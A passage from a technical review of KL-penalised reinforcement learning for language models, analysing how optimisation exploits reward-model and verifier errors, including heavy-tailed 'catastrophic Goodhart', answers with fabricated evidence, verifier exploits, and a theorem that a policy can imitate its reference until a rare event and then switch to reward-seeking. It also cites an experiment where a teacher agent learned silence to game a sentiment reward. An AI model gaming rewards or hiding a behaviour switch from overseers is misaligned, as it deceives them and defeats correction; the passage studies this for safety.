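If U is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_U, the right side is at most σ_U√(2 KL). Dividing by β√KL and squaring gives

KL ≤ 2σ_U²/β².

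If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_e, the exploited error is then at most 2σ_eσ_U/β. Doubling the price halves this limit.

For a normally distributed proxy, the tilted policy's divergence is exactly σ_U²/(2β²), a quarter of the bound. For a normal reward with a standard deviation of one and β = 0.1, as in one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, the bound is 200 nats and the exact value is 50, both far above the divergences they targeted. Penalty coefficients of this size provide little protection if training comes close to the optimum. If a run stays at 10 nats, either training stopped early or something else limited the divergence.

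### Exact results for the tilted policy

The limits so far apply to any policy with a given divergence. For the tilted policy itself, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace them with equations. They start from the log ratio of the two policies:

ln(π\*/π0) = U/β − ln Z.

Averaging both sides under π\* gives KL(π\*‖π0) = E_π\*[U]/β − ln Z. Averaging them under π0 gives −KL(π0‖π\*) = E₀[U]/β − ln Z. Subtracting one equation from the other removes ln Z:

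E_π\*[U] − E₀[U] = β { KL(π\*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π\*) }.

The gain on the proxy is the penalty coefficient β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the thermostat at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.30 and 0.41 nats, so the gain is 0.71. The square-root formula, using the standard deviation of U, would give 0.79.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate their result when they present their theorem as disproving the belief that reward grows with the square root of the divergence. Suppose U is normal under the reference with standard deviation s. Tilting raises its mean by s²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged, and the divergence is s²/(2β²) in each direction. The new identity gives a gain of β × s²/β² = s²/β, and the square-root formula gives the same gain, s × √(s²/β²). The two laws therefore agree at every β for normal rewards, and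 they agree approximately for other light-tailed rewards while the policy is close to the reference. The identity refines the square-root law by giving the exact gain instead of only an upper bound.

Their second result concerns the true reward. The tilted policy weights each outcome by w = exp(U/β)/Z, and these weights average one under the reference. The expected true reward under π\* is therefore E₀[Vw], and

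E_π\*[V] − E₀[V] = E₀[Vw] − E₀[V]E₀[w] = Cov₀(V, w).

The change in true reward is the covariance under the reference between V and the weights. Replacing V with e in this formula gives the exploited error.

Everything on the right side refers to the reference policy, so engineers could in principle forecast the effect of training before it starts. They would sample answers from the starting model, score them with the proxy and with the best available measure of true reward, and compute the covariance for each β. They could estimate the divergence from the same samples. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that such estimates of the proxy's gain typically stabilised with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly at low β, where a few high-scoring answers carry most of the weight. The forecast is for the exact optimum, which their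 comparison suggests common training methods do not reach.

They also give a formula for the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of V at the same β. It contains the factor exp(e/β), and they conclude that the proxy's impact grows exponentially as β falls. The loss does not necessarily grow that fast, even though the factor does. If V and e are jointly normal, the loss is −Cov₀(V, e)/β, which grows only in proportion to 1/β and is zero when the error is independent of the true reward.

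Averaging several reward models reduces the proxy error itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards, the gap between the resulting policy's true reward and what training on V would have achieved shrinks like 1/√n for n models. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero for every answer. Ten sensors in the same stream of warm air would not meet that assumption, because they would all read too high. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

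### A rare error with a high score

Suppose a model gives one of three kinds of answer. A plain answer is worth 0 and a helpful one is worth 1, and the proxy scores both correctly. An answer with fabricated evidence is worth −5, but the proxy scores it 10. Under the reference policy, the probabilities of plain, helpful and fabricated answers are 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is +0.27.

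| β | KL (nats) | Share fabricated | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploited error | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0 | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.16% | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.72% | 0.19 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 12% | 1.36 | −0.48 | 1.8 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 95% | 9.5 | −4.7 | 14 | −4.9 |

The true reward is highest near β = 16, where it exceeds the reference's by only 0.0014. Below about β = 8.7, the optimised policy is worse than the reference. At β = 5, for example, it is worse even though the divergence is only 0.01 nats, which most engineers would consider no change.

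*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, attributes such harm to pairs of outputs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. In this example, the proxy correctly ranks helpful answers above plain ones, and at β = 20 the benefit of that ranking slightly outweighs the harm from fabricated answers. As β falls, the weight on a fabricated answer grows as exp(10/β) and the weight on a helpful one only as exp(1/β), so the harm soon outweighs the benefit.

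The guaranteed floor, which comes from the central inequality, is fairly close to the true reward in most rows. The range bound is much looser. With M = 15, it allows an exploited error of 1.06 at β = 5, eleven times the actual error, and more than 15 at β = 1. But to compute the floor, the designer must know the average of exp(e/β), which depends almost entirely on an answer the reference policy gives once in a thousand attempts.

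This also limits forecasts from samples. A sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy has no fabricated answers 37% of the time. An engineer with such a sample would see no proxy errors and would forecast a true reward of about 0.23 at β = 1, when the actual value is −4.7.

### From the proxy's gain to the true gain

The central inequality puts an upper limit on exploited error. A result of Mroueh's supplies a lower one for the tilted policy. Let π_V be the policy that the same β would have produced from the true reward. By definition, no policy does better than π_V on the objective E[V] − β KL. Comparing this maximum with the one for U gives

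E_π\*[V] ≤ E_π\*[U] − β ln E_{π_V}[exp(e/β)].

Subtracting the reference averages turns this into a limit on the true gain, which cannot exceed the proxy's gain minus

β ln E_{π_V}[exp((e − E₀[e])/β)].

The exploited error is therefore at least this quantity. In the example above at β = 1, the exploited error is 14.2, the lower limit is 3.0, and the upper limit from the central inequality is 14.4. For the thermostat, the lower limit is slightly negative, so it is uninformative.

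Mroueh uses the result to explain why true reward eventually falls when optimisation goes too far. Suppose the quantity above is at least δ times the divergence of π_V from the reference. Then the true gain is at most σ√(2 KL(π\*‖π0)) − δ KL(π_V‖π0). If both divergences keep growing at similar rates, the subtracted term eventually exceeds the square root and the true gain must become negative. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends largely on the assumption that overestimation grows at least in proportion to divergence from the reference. Whether a particular reward model behaves that way is an empirical matter.

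Similar limits apply to selection without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under mild conditions, its divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred. For an error in a range of width M, Pinsker's inequality then limits the exploited error to 84% of M with ten answers but gives no useful limit with a hundred. Mroueh calculates how far best-of-n can move the probability of any event, which gives tighter limits of 70% of M with ten answers and 95% with a hundred. These limits are tighter because they take into account how best-of-n changes the policy, whereas Pinsker's inequality assumes the worst case for a given divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to a softened version of best-of-n, in which a temperature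 sets how strongly the proxy influences the choice.

### Bounded error without improvement

A policy can stay well within every limit in this section and still be worse than the reference, because the limits concern the error that optimisation adds, and a small added error can outweigh a smaller gain. The covariance formula shows which is larger for a weak tilt. When β is large, the weights are approximately 1 + (U − E₀[U])/β, so the change in true reward is approximately Cov₀(U, V)/β. If the covariance is positive, a large enough β guarantees some improvement, although the fabricated-evidence example shows how small it may be. If the covariance is negative, even a very weak tilt lowers the true reward.

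Wahi gives an example of each kind, using five possible outputs and a reference with a true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As β falls, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The second proxy gives 0.9 to a worthless output that the reference produces half the time. The second proxy's covariance with the true reward is −0.028, and the true reward declines from the start as β falls. A penalty for departing from the reference offers little protection against proxy errors on the outputs the reference already produces most often.

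The worst-case bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the earlier example of faulty tests, a policy that gives only passing answers diverges from the reference by 1.61 nats. Pinsker's inequality would allow exploits to rise by 90 percentage points at that divergence, but they rise by only four, from 1% to 5%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves more generally that when exploits and correct answers receive the same reward, the tilted policy preserves the reference's ratio between them for each prompt, whatever the value of β.

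The share of passing answers that are exploits can change across a set of prompts even if it stays the same on each prompt. Suppose that on half the prompts the reference policy passes 50% of the time, always correctly, and on the other half it passes 1% of the time, always by an exploit. Exploits make up about 2% of all passing answers. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy's pass rate approaches 100% on every prompt, so the share of exploits rises toward half.

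Training by gradient steps can change the ratio even on a single prompt, because a network uses the same parameters for many answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse such training on a verifier's reward, without a KL term, and identify two influences on the exploits' share. The first always favours exploits over correct answers and, other things being equal, grows with the exploits' current share. The second depends on how the network generalises. If the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers, the second influence adds to the first. Otherwise, it may outweigh the first.

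Moya and colleagues then prove that no correction using only the information that training produces can guarantee fewer exploits without also reducing correct answers. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with the correct answers in one being the exploits in the other. Training would generate identical records in both, so any correction that helped in one would do damage in the other. A KL penalty uses only the policy, the reference and the verifier's scores, so they conclude that this kind of regularisation cannot provide the guarantee either. Their own method adds audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. In their experiments with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audit-based correction reversed the trend.

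## Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL charge

When the error is heavy-tailed, the limits on average exploited error become infinite, and a tighter inequality would not make them finite. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, other policies can achieve any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The true reward of these policies need not exceed the reference's.

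### A gain of 20 for a hundredth of a nat

Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds any threshold t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t². Its average is 2, and the rewards above t average 2t. The proof builds a new policy from such a distribution.

1. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of rewards above t from 1/t² to c/t, and reduce the probability of the rest to compensate. Within each group, keep the relative probabilities as they were.

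2. The rewards above t now contribute about (c/t) × 2t = 2c to the average. The gain is therefore about 2c, wherever the threshold lies.

3. The log ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, one for each group, so the divergence is (c/t) ln(ct) + (1 − c/t) ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − 1/t²)]. As t grows, both terms shrink to zero, the first because t grows faster than its logarithm.

In the table, c = 10. The last column shows the most that the same divergence could add to a sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 1.

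| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Proxy gain | KL (nats) | Sub-Gaussian ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20.0 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.0105 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |

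The gain can exceed 20. Kwa and colleagues also plot a version where the probability above the threshold is 1/t^0.8, which falls a little more slowly than c/t. With the tail used here and a threshold of one billion, this version's gain is 126 at a divergence of 0.0000015 nats.

For other tails, the divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the probability of a reward above t under the reference. If p is exp(−t), the logarithm is t, and the divergence settles near c instead of vanishing. For a standard normal reward, the logarithm is about t²/2, so the divergence grows with t. The exponential tail therefore separates heavier tails, for which the divergence vanishes, from lighter ones, for which it grows.

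### No optimum at any price

Raising the penalty weight does not help. At β = 1,000, the policy with a threshold of 10,000 gains 20 and incurs a penalty of 10.5, for a net gain of 9.5. With a threshold of one million, the penalty is only 0.15. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that preceded the paper, points out that the penalised objective has no maximum when errors are heavy-tailed. The normalising sum Z is infinite, so the tilted policy does not exist.

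If the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes. For example, if it is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can change its average by at most 0.145 in either direction, so nearly all of the 20 points are error. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this large rise in proxy reward with almost no change in true reward. If the true reward is heavy-tailed too, the divergence limits neither the true reward nor the error. In the discussion below their post, one of them writes that any combination is then possible, including infinite true reward with infinitely negative error.

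The construction also works for language models, because any distribution over texts can be expressed as next-token probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on the text's reward. Texts with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities, so expressing the policy token by token adds no further divergence.

### Light tails help if the error is independent

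Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This follows from the tilted policy's weights, which are exp(V/β) × exp(e/β). When the error is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V. The error therefore has no effect on the distribution of V, and the designers get the same true reward as with a perfect proxy at the same β, but with a larger divergence.

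The theorem requires a stronger condition than the one stated. An exponential tail counts as light, but with one, the average of exp(e/β) becomes infinite once β falls below some positive value, and below that value no optimal policy exists. The argument holds as β goes to zero only if both quantities have tails thinner than any exponential, as normal distributions do.

Independence is harder to grant. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice, and they show that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of the true reward, V. In their example, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They select outcomes above an ever higher proxy threshold and give the limit of the true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, because almost every outcome that passes a high threshold has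 V between −1 and 1, and within that range a higher V can pass with a smaller error. The true reward stops growing under either limit. The KL-penalised policy also has a limit of 1, and at β = 0.5 its true reward is 0.49, compared with 2 for an accurate proxy.

Even with light tails, tilting toward the proxy can lower the true reward if the error has a strong enough negative dependence on it. Let the true reward V and the error e be jointly normal, with variances 1 and 4 and covariance −1.5. Tilting then raises the proxy by 2/β and lowers the true reward by 0.5/β. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* finds that the true reward keeps rising in the jointly normal case whatever the covariance, but its theorem assumes that the true reward varies more than the error, which excludes this example.

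Differences in spread between good and bad answers have a similar effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies reward-model scores for answers that are either correct or incorrect. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, and the correct answers have the higher average but the smaller spread, best-of-n sampling improves at first as n grows but eventually selects wrong answers almost every time. The same happens under a KL penalty as β falls. Suppose half the reference's answers are correct, with mean score 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The tilted policy is then right 60% of the time at β = 1.25, less than half the time below β = 0.625, and less than 3% of the time at β = 0.3.

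El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the error's tail also determines the outcome of selection by threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its original value as the threshold rises. The outcome can be worse when the two are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example in which large errors tend to accompany a low true reward, and the true reward falls to its minimum. A heavier tail is not always more damaging, since the true reward in this example falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

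### The tails of reward models

Whether this threatens RLHF depends on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues had no access to the true reward, so they examined the proxy rewards. They consider it unusual for the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities to be light-tailed, so they treat light-tailed proxy rewards as strong evidence of light-tailed error.

They tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than normal. The results on random tokens matter less, because no developer would use a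 policy that writes random tokens as the reference.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding texts that make language models misbehave. The best input scored 2.2377, and Llama's log probability of writing it was −1,339.70. A policy that used this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would diverge by

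0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats.

Kwa and colleagues report a gain in reward of 0.02571, but their printed calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. Adding the two numbers in parentheses instead of subtracting gives the reported figure, so Llama's average reward may have been −0.3329. Either gain is negligible. With a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, the policy could instead have produced only the best-scoring text in every 630,000.

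Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of reward scores closely follow a normal curve across prompts and models, even where the body of the distribution is skewed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

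Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted tails to the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to 30,000 completions from each of four language models. The first fits at the main threshold suggested very heavy tails, with shape parameters between 0.9 and 1.2, where zero means an exponential-type tail. But the scores were probabilities and could not exceed one. After Zhou converted them to log odds, the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0, which means light tails. An apparent difference of 0.28 between two conditions in a pilot with 2,000 prompts shrank to 0.009 with 30,000. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. Because the study used toxicity scores, it gives a reason for caution about the method but no direct evidence about reward models.

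The term "tail index" can also mislead. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates one for each prompt, but the index measures how densely answers cluster near the maximum reward. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every exponential moment is finite and they are not heavy-tailed.

A sample from the reference policy can show that the tail is light only within the range of scores sampled. If one text in a million had a score from a heavy tail, a sample of 30,000 would miss all such texts 97% of the time. Attacks suggest that unusual scores exist. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to send token sequences directly to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, using a method that often finds nonsense with abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. However, this tail came from the attacking policy, and the theorem concerns the tail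 under the reference policy.

### Rewards from markets and stopwatches

There is less reason to expect light tails in rewards that come from the world than in rewards from a learned model. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares for profit. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) estimates a tail index of about 2.5 for daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If a power law with that index held throughout the tail, the chance of a return above x would shrink like 1/x^2.5, and every exponential moment would be infinite. *Lévy-Flow Models* presents the estimate only as evidence that the tails are much heavier than normal.

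Speed is another such reward. Several groups train language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the median speed-up over 250 tasks was 1.42, the mean was 3.12 and the largest was 120. That one result adds about 0.48 to the mean. These figures show how far a single measurement can be from the rest, whether the program is that fast or exploits a flaw in the timing. They are a finished system's results across tasks, so they do not show how speed-ups are distributed for one task under the starting model.

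### Training on rewards made heavy-tailed

Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues made a heavy-tailed one to see what training would do. They used PPO to train a Pythia model with one billion parameters. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, which served as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, "the" filled the completions, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

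They also tested best-of-n on synthetic numbers, with n up to 65,536 and a true reward that varied twice as much as most of the errors. The true reward kept rising when the errors were normal, but when they were lognormal or followed Student's t-distribution, it rose and then fell in all six combinations, usually peaking between 100 and 1,000 samples.

Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which left the ranking of answers unchanged. As the policy moved away from the reference under a KL penalty with β = 1, the transformed reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model, their stand-in for the true reward, rose and then collapsed. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the tail's shape, because the transformation also made high rewards much larger. The 8th power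 turns a reward of 3 into 6,561, so with β fixed, the penalty became far weaker relative to high rewards.

### Objections to the theorem

A language model can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and the tilted policy always exists. But that policy may still not do what the designer wants. Suppose the reward follows the 1/t² tail up to a maximum of one million, which has the remaining probability of one in a trillion. The average reward is still about 2, but the tilted policy chooses extreme answers more than half the time unless β exceeds about 36,000.

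A better objection is that the theorem proves such policies exist but does not predict that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues accept this. There is no optimum to converge to, so the outcome depends on the training process. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow, which might let the true reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about a cap on divergence. Using a toy model, they argue informally that once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can free some of the divergence budget by making its ordinary answers worse.

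People also disagree about whether such a policy would be detected. The policy with a threshold of 10,000 matches the reference in 999 answers out of 1,000, so someone who reads its output may notice nothing. A commenter on the blog post objected that training would have to encounter the extreme rewards to learn from them, and that these rewards would stand out in the logs. The authors changed "impossible" to "difficult" in response. For ordinary training, the commenter's position seems stronger, because ten million samples from the reference have only a 10% chance of including a reward above 10,000 but include about a thousand above 100. A policy that learned to pursue extreme rewards would probably start with those above 100, which would be visible in the logs. One author still worries about future training methods that optimise better and are too opaque for people to spot outliers in the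 rewards.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported falling true reward, even though reward models appear light-tailed and light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and true reward are dependent. They also suggest that better searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in that study might have differed from open ones. They think the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

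### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap the proxy. In the 1/t² example, a cap of 100 changes the reward of only one answer in 10,000. With that cap, no policy can gain more than about 0.5 at a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats, whereas the earlier construction gained 20 without it.

Designers already bound rewards in several ways. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer from each score and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that never exceeds one. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps its reward for speed once a kernel is four times as fast as the baseline. CUDA-L1 smooths and clips sudden jumps in reward. *CUDA Agent* (2026) replaces the raw speed-up with fixed rewards for reaching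 particular milestones. This bounded reward produced faster kernels than the raw speed-up did, and about as many correct ones.

The bound has to apply to each answer's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead, because a few extreme answers can bring this bounded average close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence. After that, the policy gains nothing from improving its ordinary answers.

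Bounding the proxy reward can also introduce new error. Clipping has worked for Atari games, where researchers commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped receives the same reward for a modest loss beyond the limit as for a ruinous one. If the true loss is a million and the clipped reward is −1, the proxy overrates the outcome by 999,999. The error then remains heavy-tailed even though the proxy is bounded, and a policy can make ruinous losses much more likely with little change in either its proxy reward or its KL divergence.

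## When the reference policy is itself an unsafe anchor

Capping a proxy reward limits the reward from a rare outcome, but it does nothing about bad outcomes that the reference policy already produces. Every bound so far is relative to that policy. A KL penalty protects only against actions that the reference policy is very unlikely to take, and a policy can keep doing everything else the reference does without being penalized.

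Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to limit how far a trained policy's rate of exploiting a faulty verifier can differ from the reference's. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the two rates can differ by at most ten percentage points. If the reference exploits the verifier in 1% of its answers, the trained policy does so in at most 11%. If the reference's rate is 30%, the limit rises to 40%, and even a policy identical to the reference exploits the verifier in 30% of its answers.

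Pulling the policy towards the reference can even do harm. Moya and colleagues describe a verifier that accepts both a correct and an incorrect answer, and a policy that already favours the correct one more than the reference does. A penalty that restores the reference's ratio between the two answers then makes errors more frequent. A KL penalty would have the same effect here, because both answers earn the same reward, so only the penalty moves the policy between them.

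The starting model also affects the course of training. In simulations without a KL penalty, Moya and colleagues varied the share of exploits among the answers that the verifier initially accepted. When exploits made up 10% of these answers, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The language model in their audit experiment started from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

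### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A designer might avoid this problem by choosing a reference that imitates people who never commit the act in question. Language models begin as imitators of a sort, since they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such an imitator does not keep a policy close to the people it imitates.

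KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, while an imitator presses it once in a thousand opportunities. The person's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the person. If an optimised policy is allowed one nat of divergence from the imitator per opportunity, it could press the button 22% of the time.

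Training on a person's behaviour reduces KL(person‖imitator), which averages over what the person does. Giving a small probability to acts the person never takes adds almost nothing to this loss, because it only takes a little probability away from the acts the person does take. The later penalty limits KL(policy‖imitator). Neither the training nor the penalty limits KL(policy‖person), which is what the designer cares about.

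In familiar situations, more data can shrink the probability that an imitator assigns to acts it has never seen. But a well-calibrated imitator should still leave some probability on such acts in an unfamiliar situation, because it lacks the evidence to exclude them, and an optimiser can seek them out.

### The cost of a switch

A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about the person it imitates, each of which assigns probabilities to the person's next action. It averages these predictions, weighting each hypothesis by its prior plausibility and by how well it has predicted the person so far. Because of this averaging, a lasting change of behaviour incurs a surprisingly small KL penalty.

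Suppose the imitator gives 99.9% of the weight to the hypothesis that the person never does X, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that the person does X at every step from now on. A policy that starts doing X incurs a KL penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, on the first step. That step rules out the first hypothesis, so the imitator then predicts X with certainty and further X's add no penalty. If the imitator instead gave X an independent probability of 0.1% at each step, the penalty for doing X a hundred times would be about 691 nats.

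Cohen and colleagues formalise this in a theorem about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction whose hypotheses include every computer program that outputs probabilities. A program n bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem puts an upper bound on the KL penalty for pursuing near-maximal proxy reward once E occurs.

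1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected proxy reward above some target just below the maximum. The program needs a definition of the proxy, a number that encodes the target, and some search code.

2. Take any program that might describe the person, and add an instruction to switch to the reward-seeking policy once E has happened. Let Δ be the number of bits this adds. It covers the shortest descriptions of E, the proxy and the target number, plus a constant for the code.

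3. The altered program has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.

4. Alter every program in this way. The weights of the originals sum to one, so when E first happens the altered programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

5. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log ratio never exceeds Δ ln 2, so the KL divergence cannot exceed it either.

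The theorem as printed divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that is still true.

The limit does not depend on how safely the person behaved or how much data the imitator had. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of any event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of step one trillion, for example, is unprecedented when it happens and takes only a few symbols to specify. If nothing makes early action urgent, a policy can imitate the reference until such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget to switch to different behavior.

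### How much rests on the idealisation

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network does not keep an explicit list of programs. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but they do not assume that results about the ideal carry over to networks. They defend the theorem on the grounds that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If a KL penalty fails even with an imitator that reasons this way, better prediction alone is unlikely to fix it.

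The size of Δ is also uncertain. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of plain text. Cohen and colleagues call the constant for the code small, but that code has to include a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee the switch only for budgets above 693 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. It is more worrying for a long-running agent whose budget grows with its output. At 0.01 nats per token, that budget would reach 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens.

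The theorem also does not establish whether the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent in the real world could secure it permanently only by taking control of its own reward signal. If the proxy were accurate, the same proof would show that good policies incur only a small KL penalty.

Predictions of reward may extend to less familiar situations than predictions of what a person would do, because success is often easier to recognise than normal conduct. A parcel has arrived when it reaches the right address, even if no courier ever took that route. An agent may therefore find high reward in a situation too unfamiliar for the imitator to predict behaviour. The theorem partly covers cases where the agent can't, because the expected reward in it is based on a Bayesian prediction of what will follow each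 action, and the maximum is low if no action looks promising.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real model leaves similar openings, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, as the reference policy for an agent that wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. They chose the version trained only to predict text. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies, and the agent's reward was the sentiment of each reply, scored from 0 to 1 by a separate classifier. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

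They first tried a fixed penalty per nat but could not find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of KL divergence for each episode. At each token, a small network proposed changes to Mixtral's probabilities and chose how much of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixed the proposal with Mixtral's probabilities to match that amount. They trained the agent with PPO for six million steps and raised the budget gradually over the first half, to a final value of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

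With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the spacing change and the teacher fell silent less reliably, but it still used almost all of its budget trying to stay silent.

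GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the less optimised teacher in most of them:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

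The results in the middle column have margins of error of about four percentage points. This is what 300 independent comparisons would give, so the margins probably leave out differences between training runs. There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The figures for 10 nats therefore describe only the three agents that optimised the proxy successfully. The judge was also a model, and the experiment used a single task. Still, the direction of the result is easy to believe, because a teacher who answers a student with silence is plainly worse.

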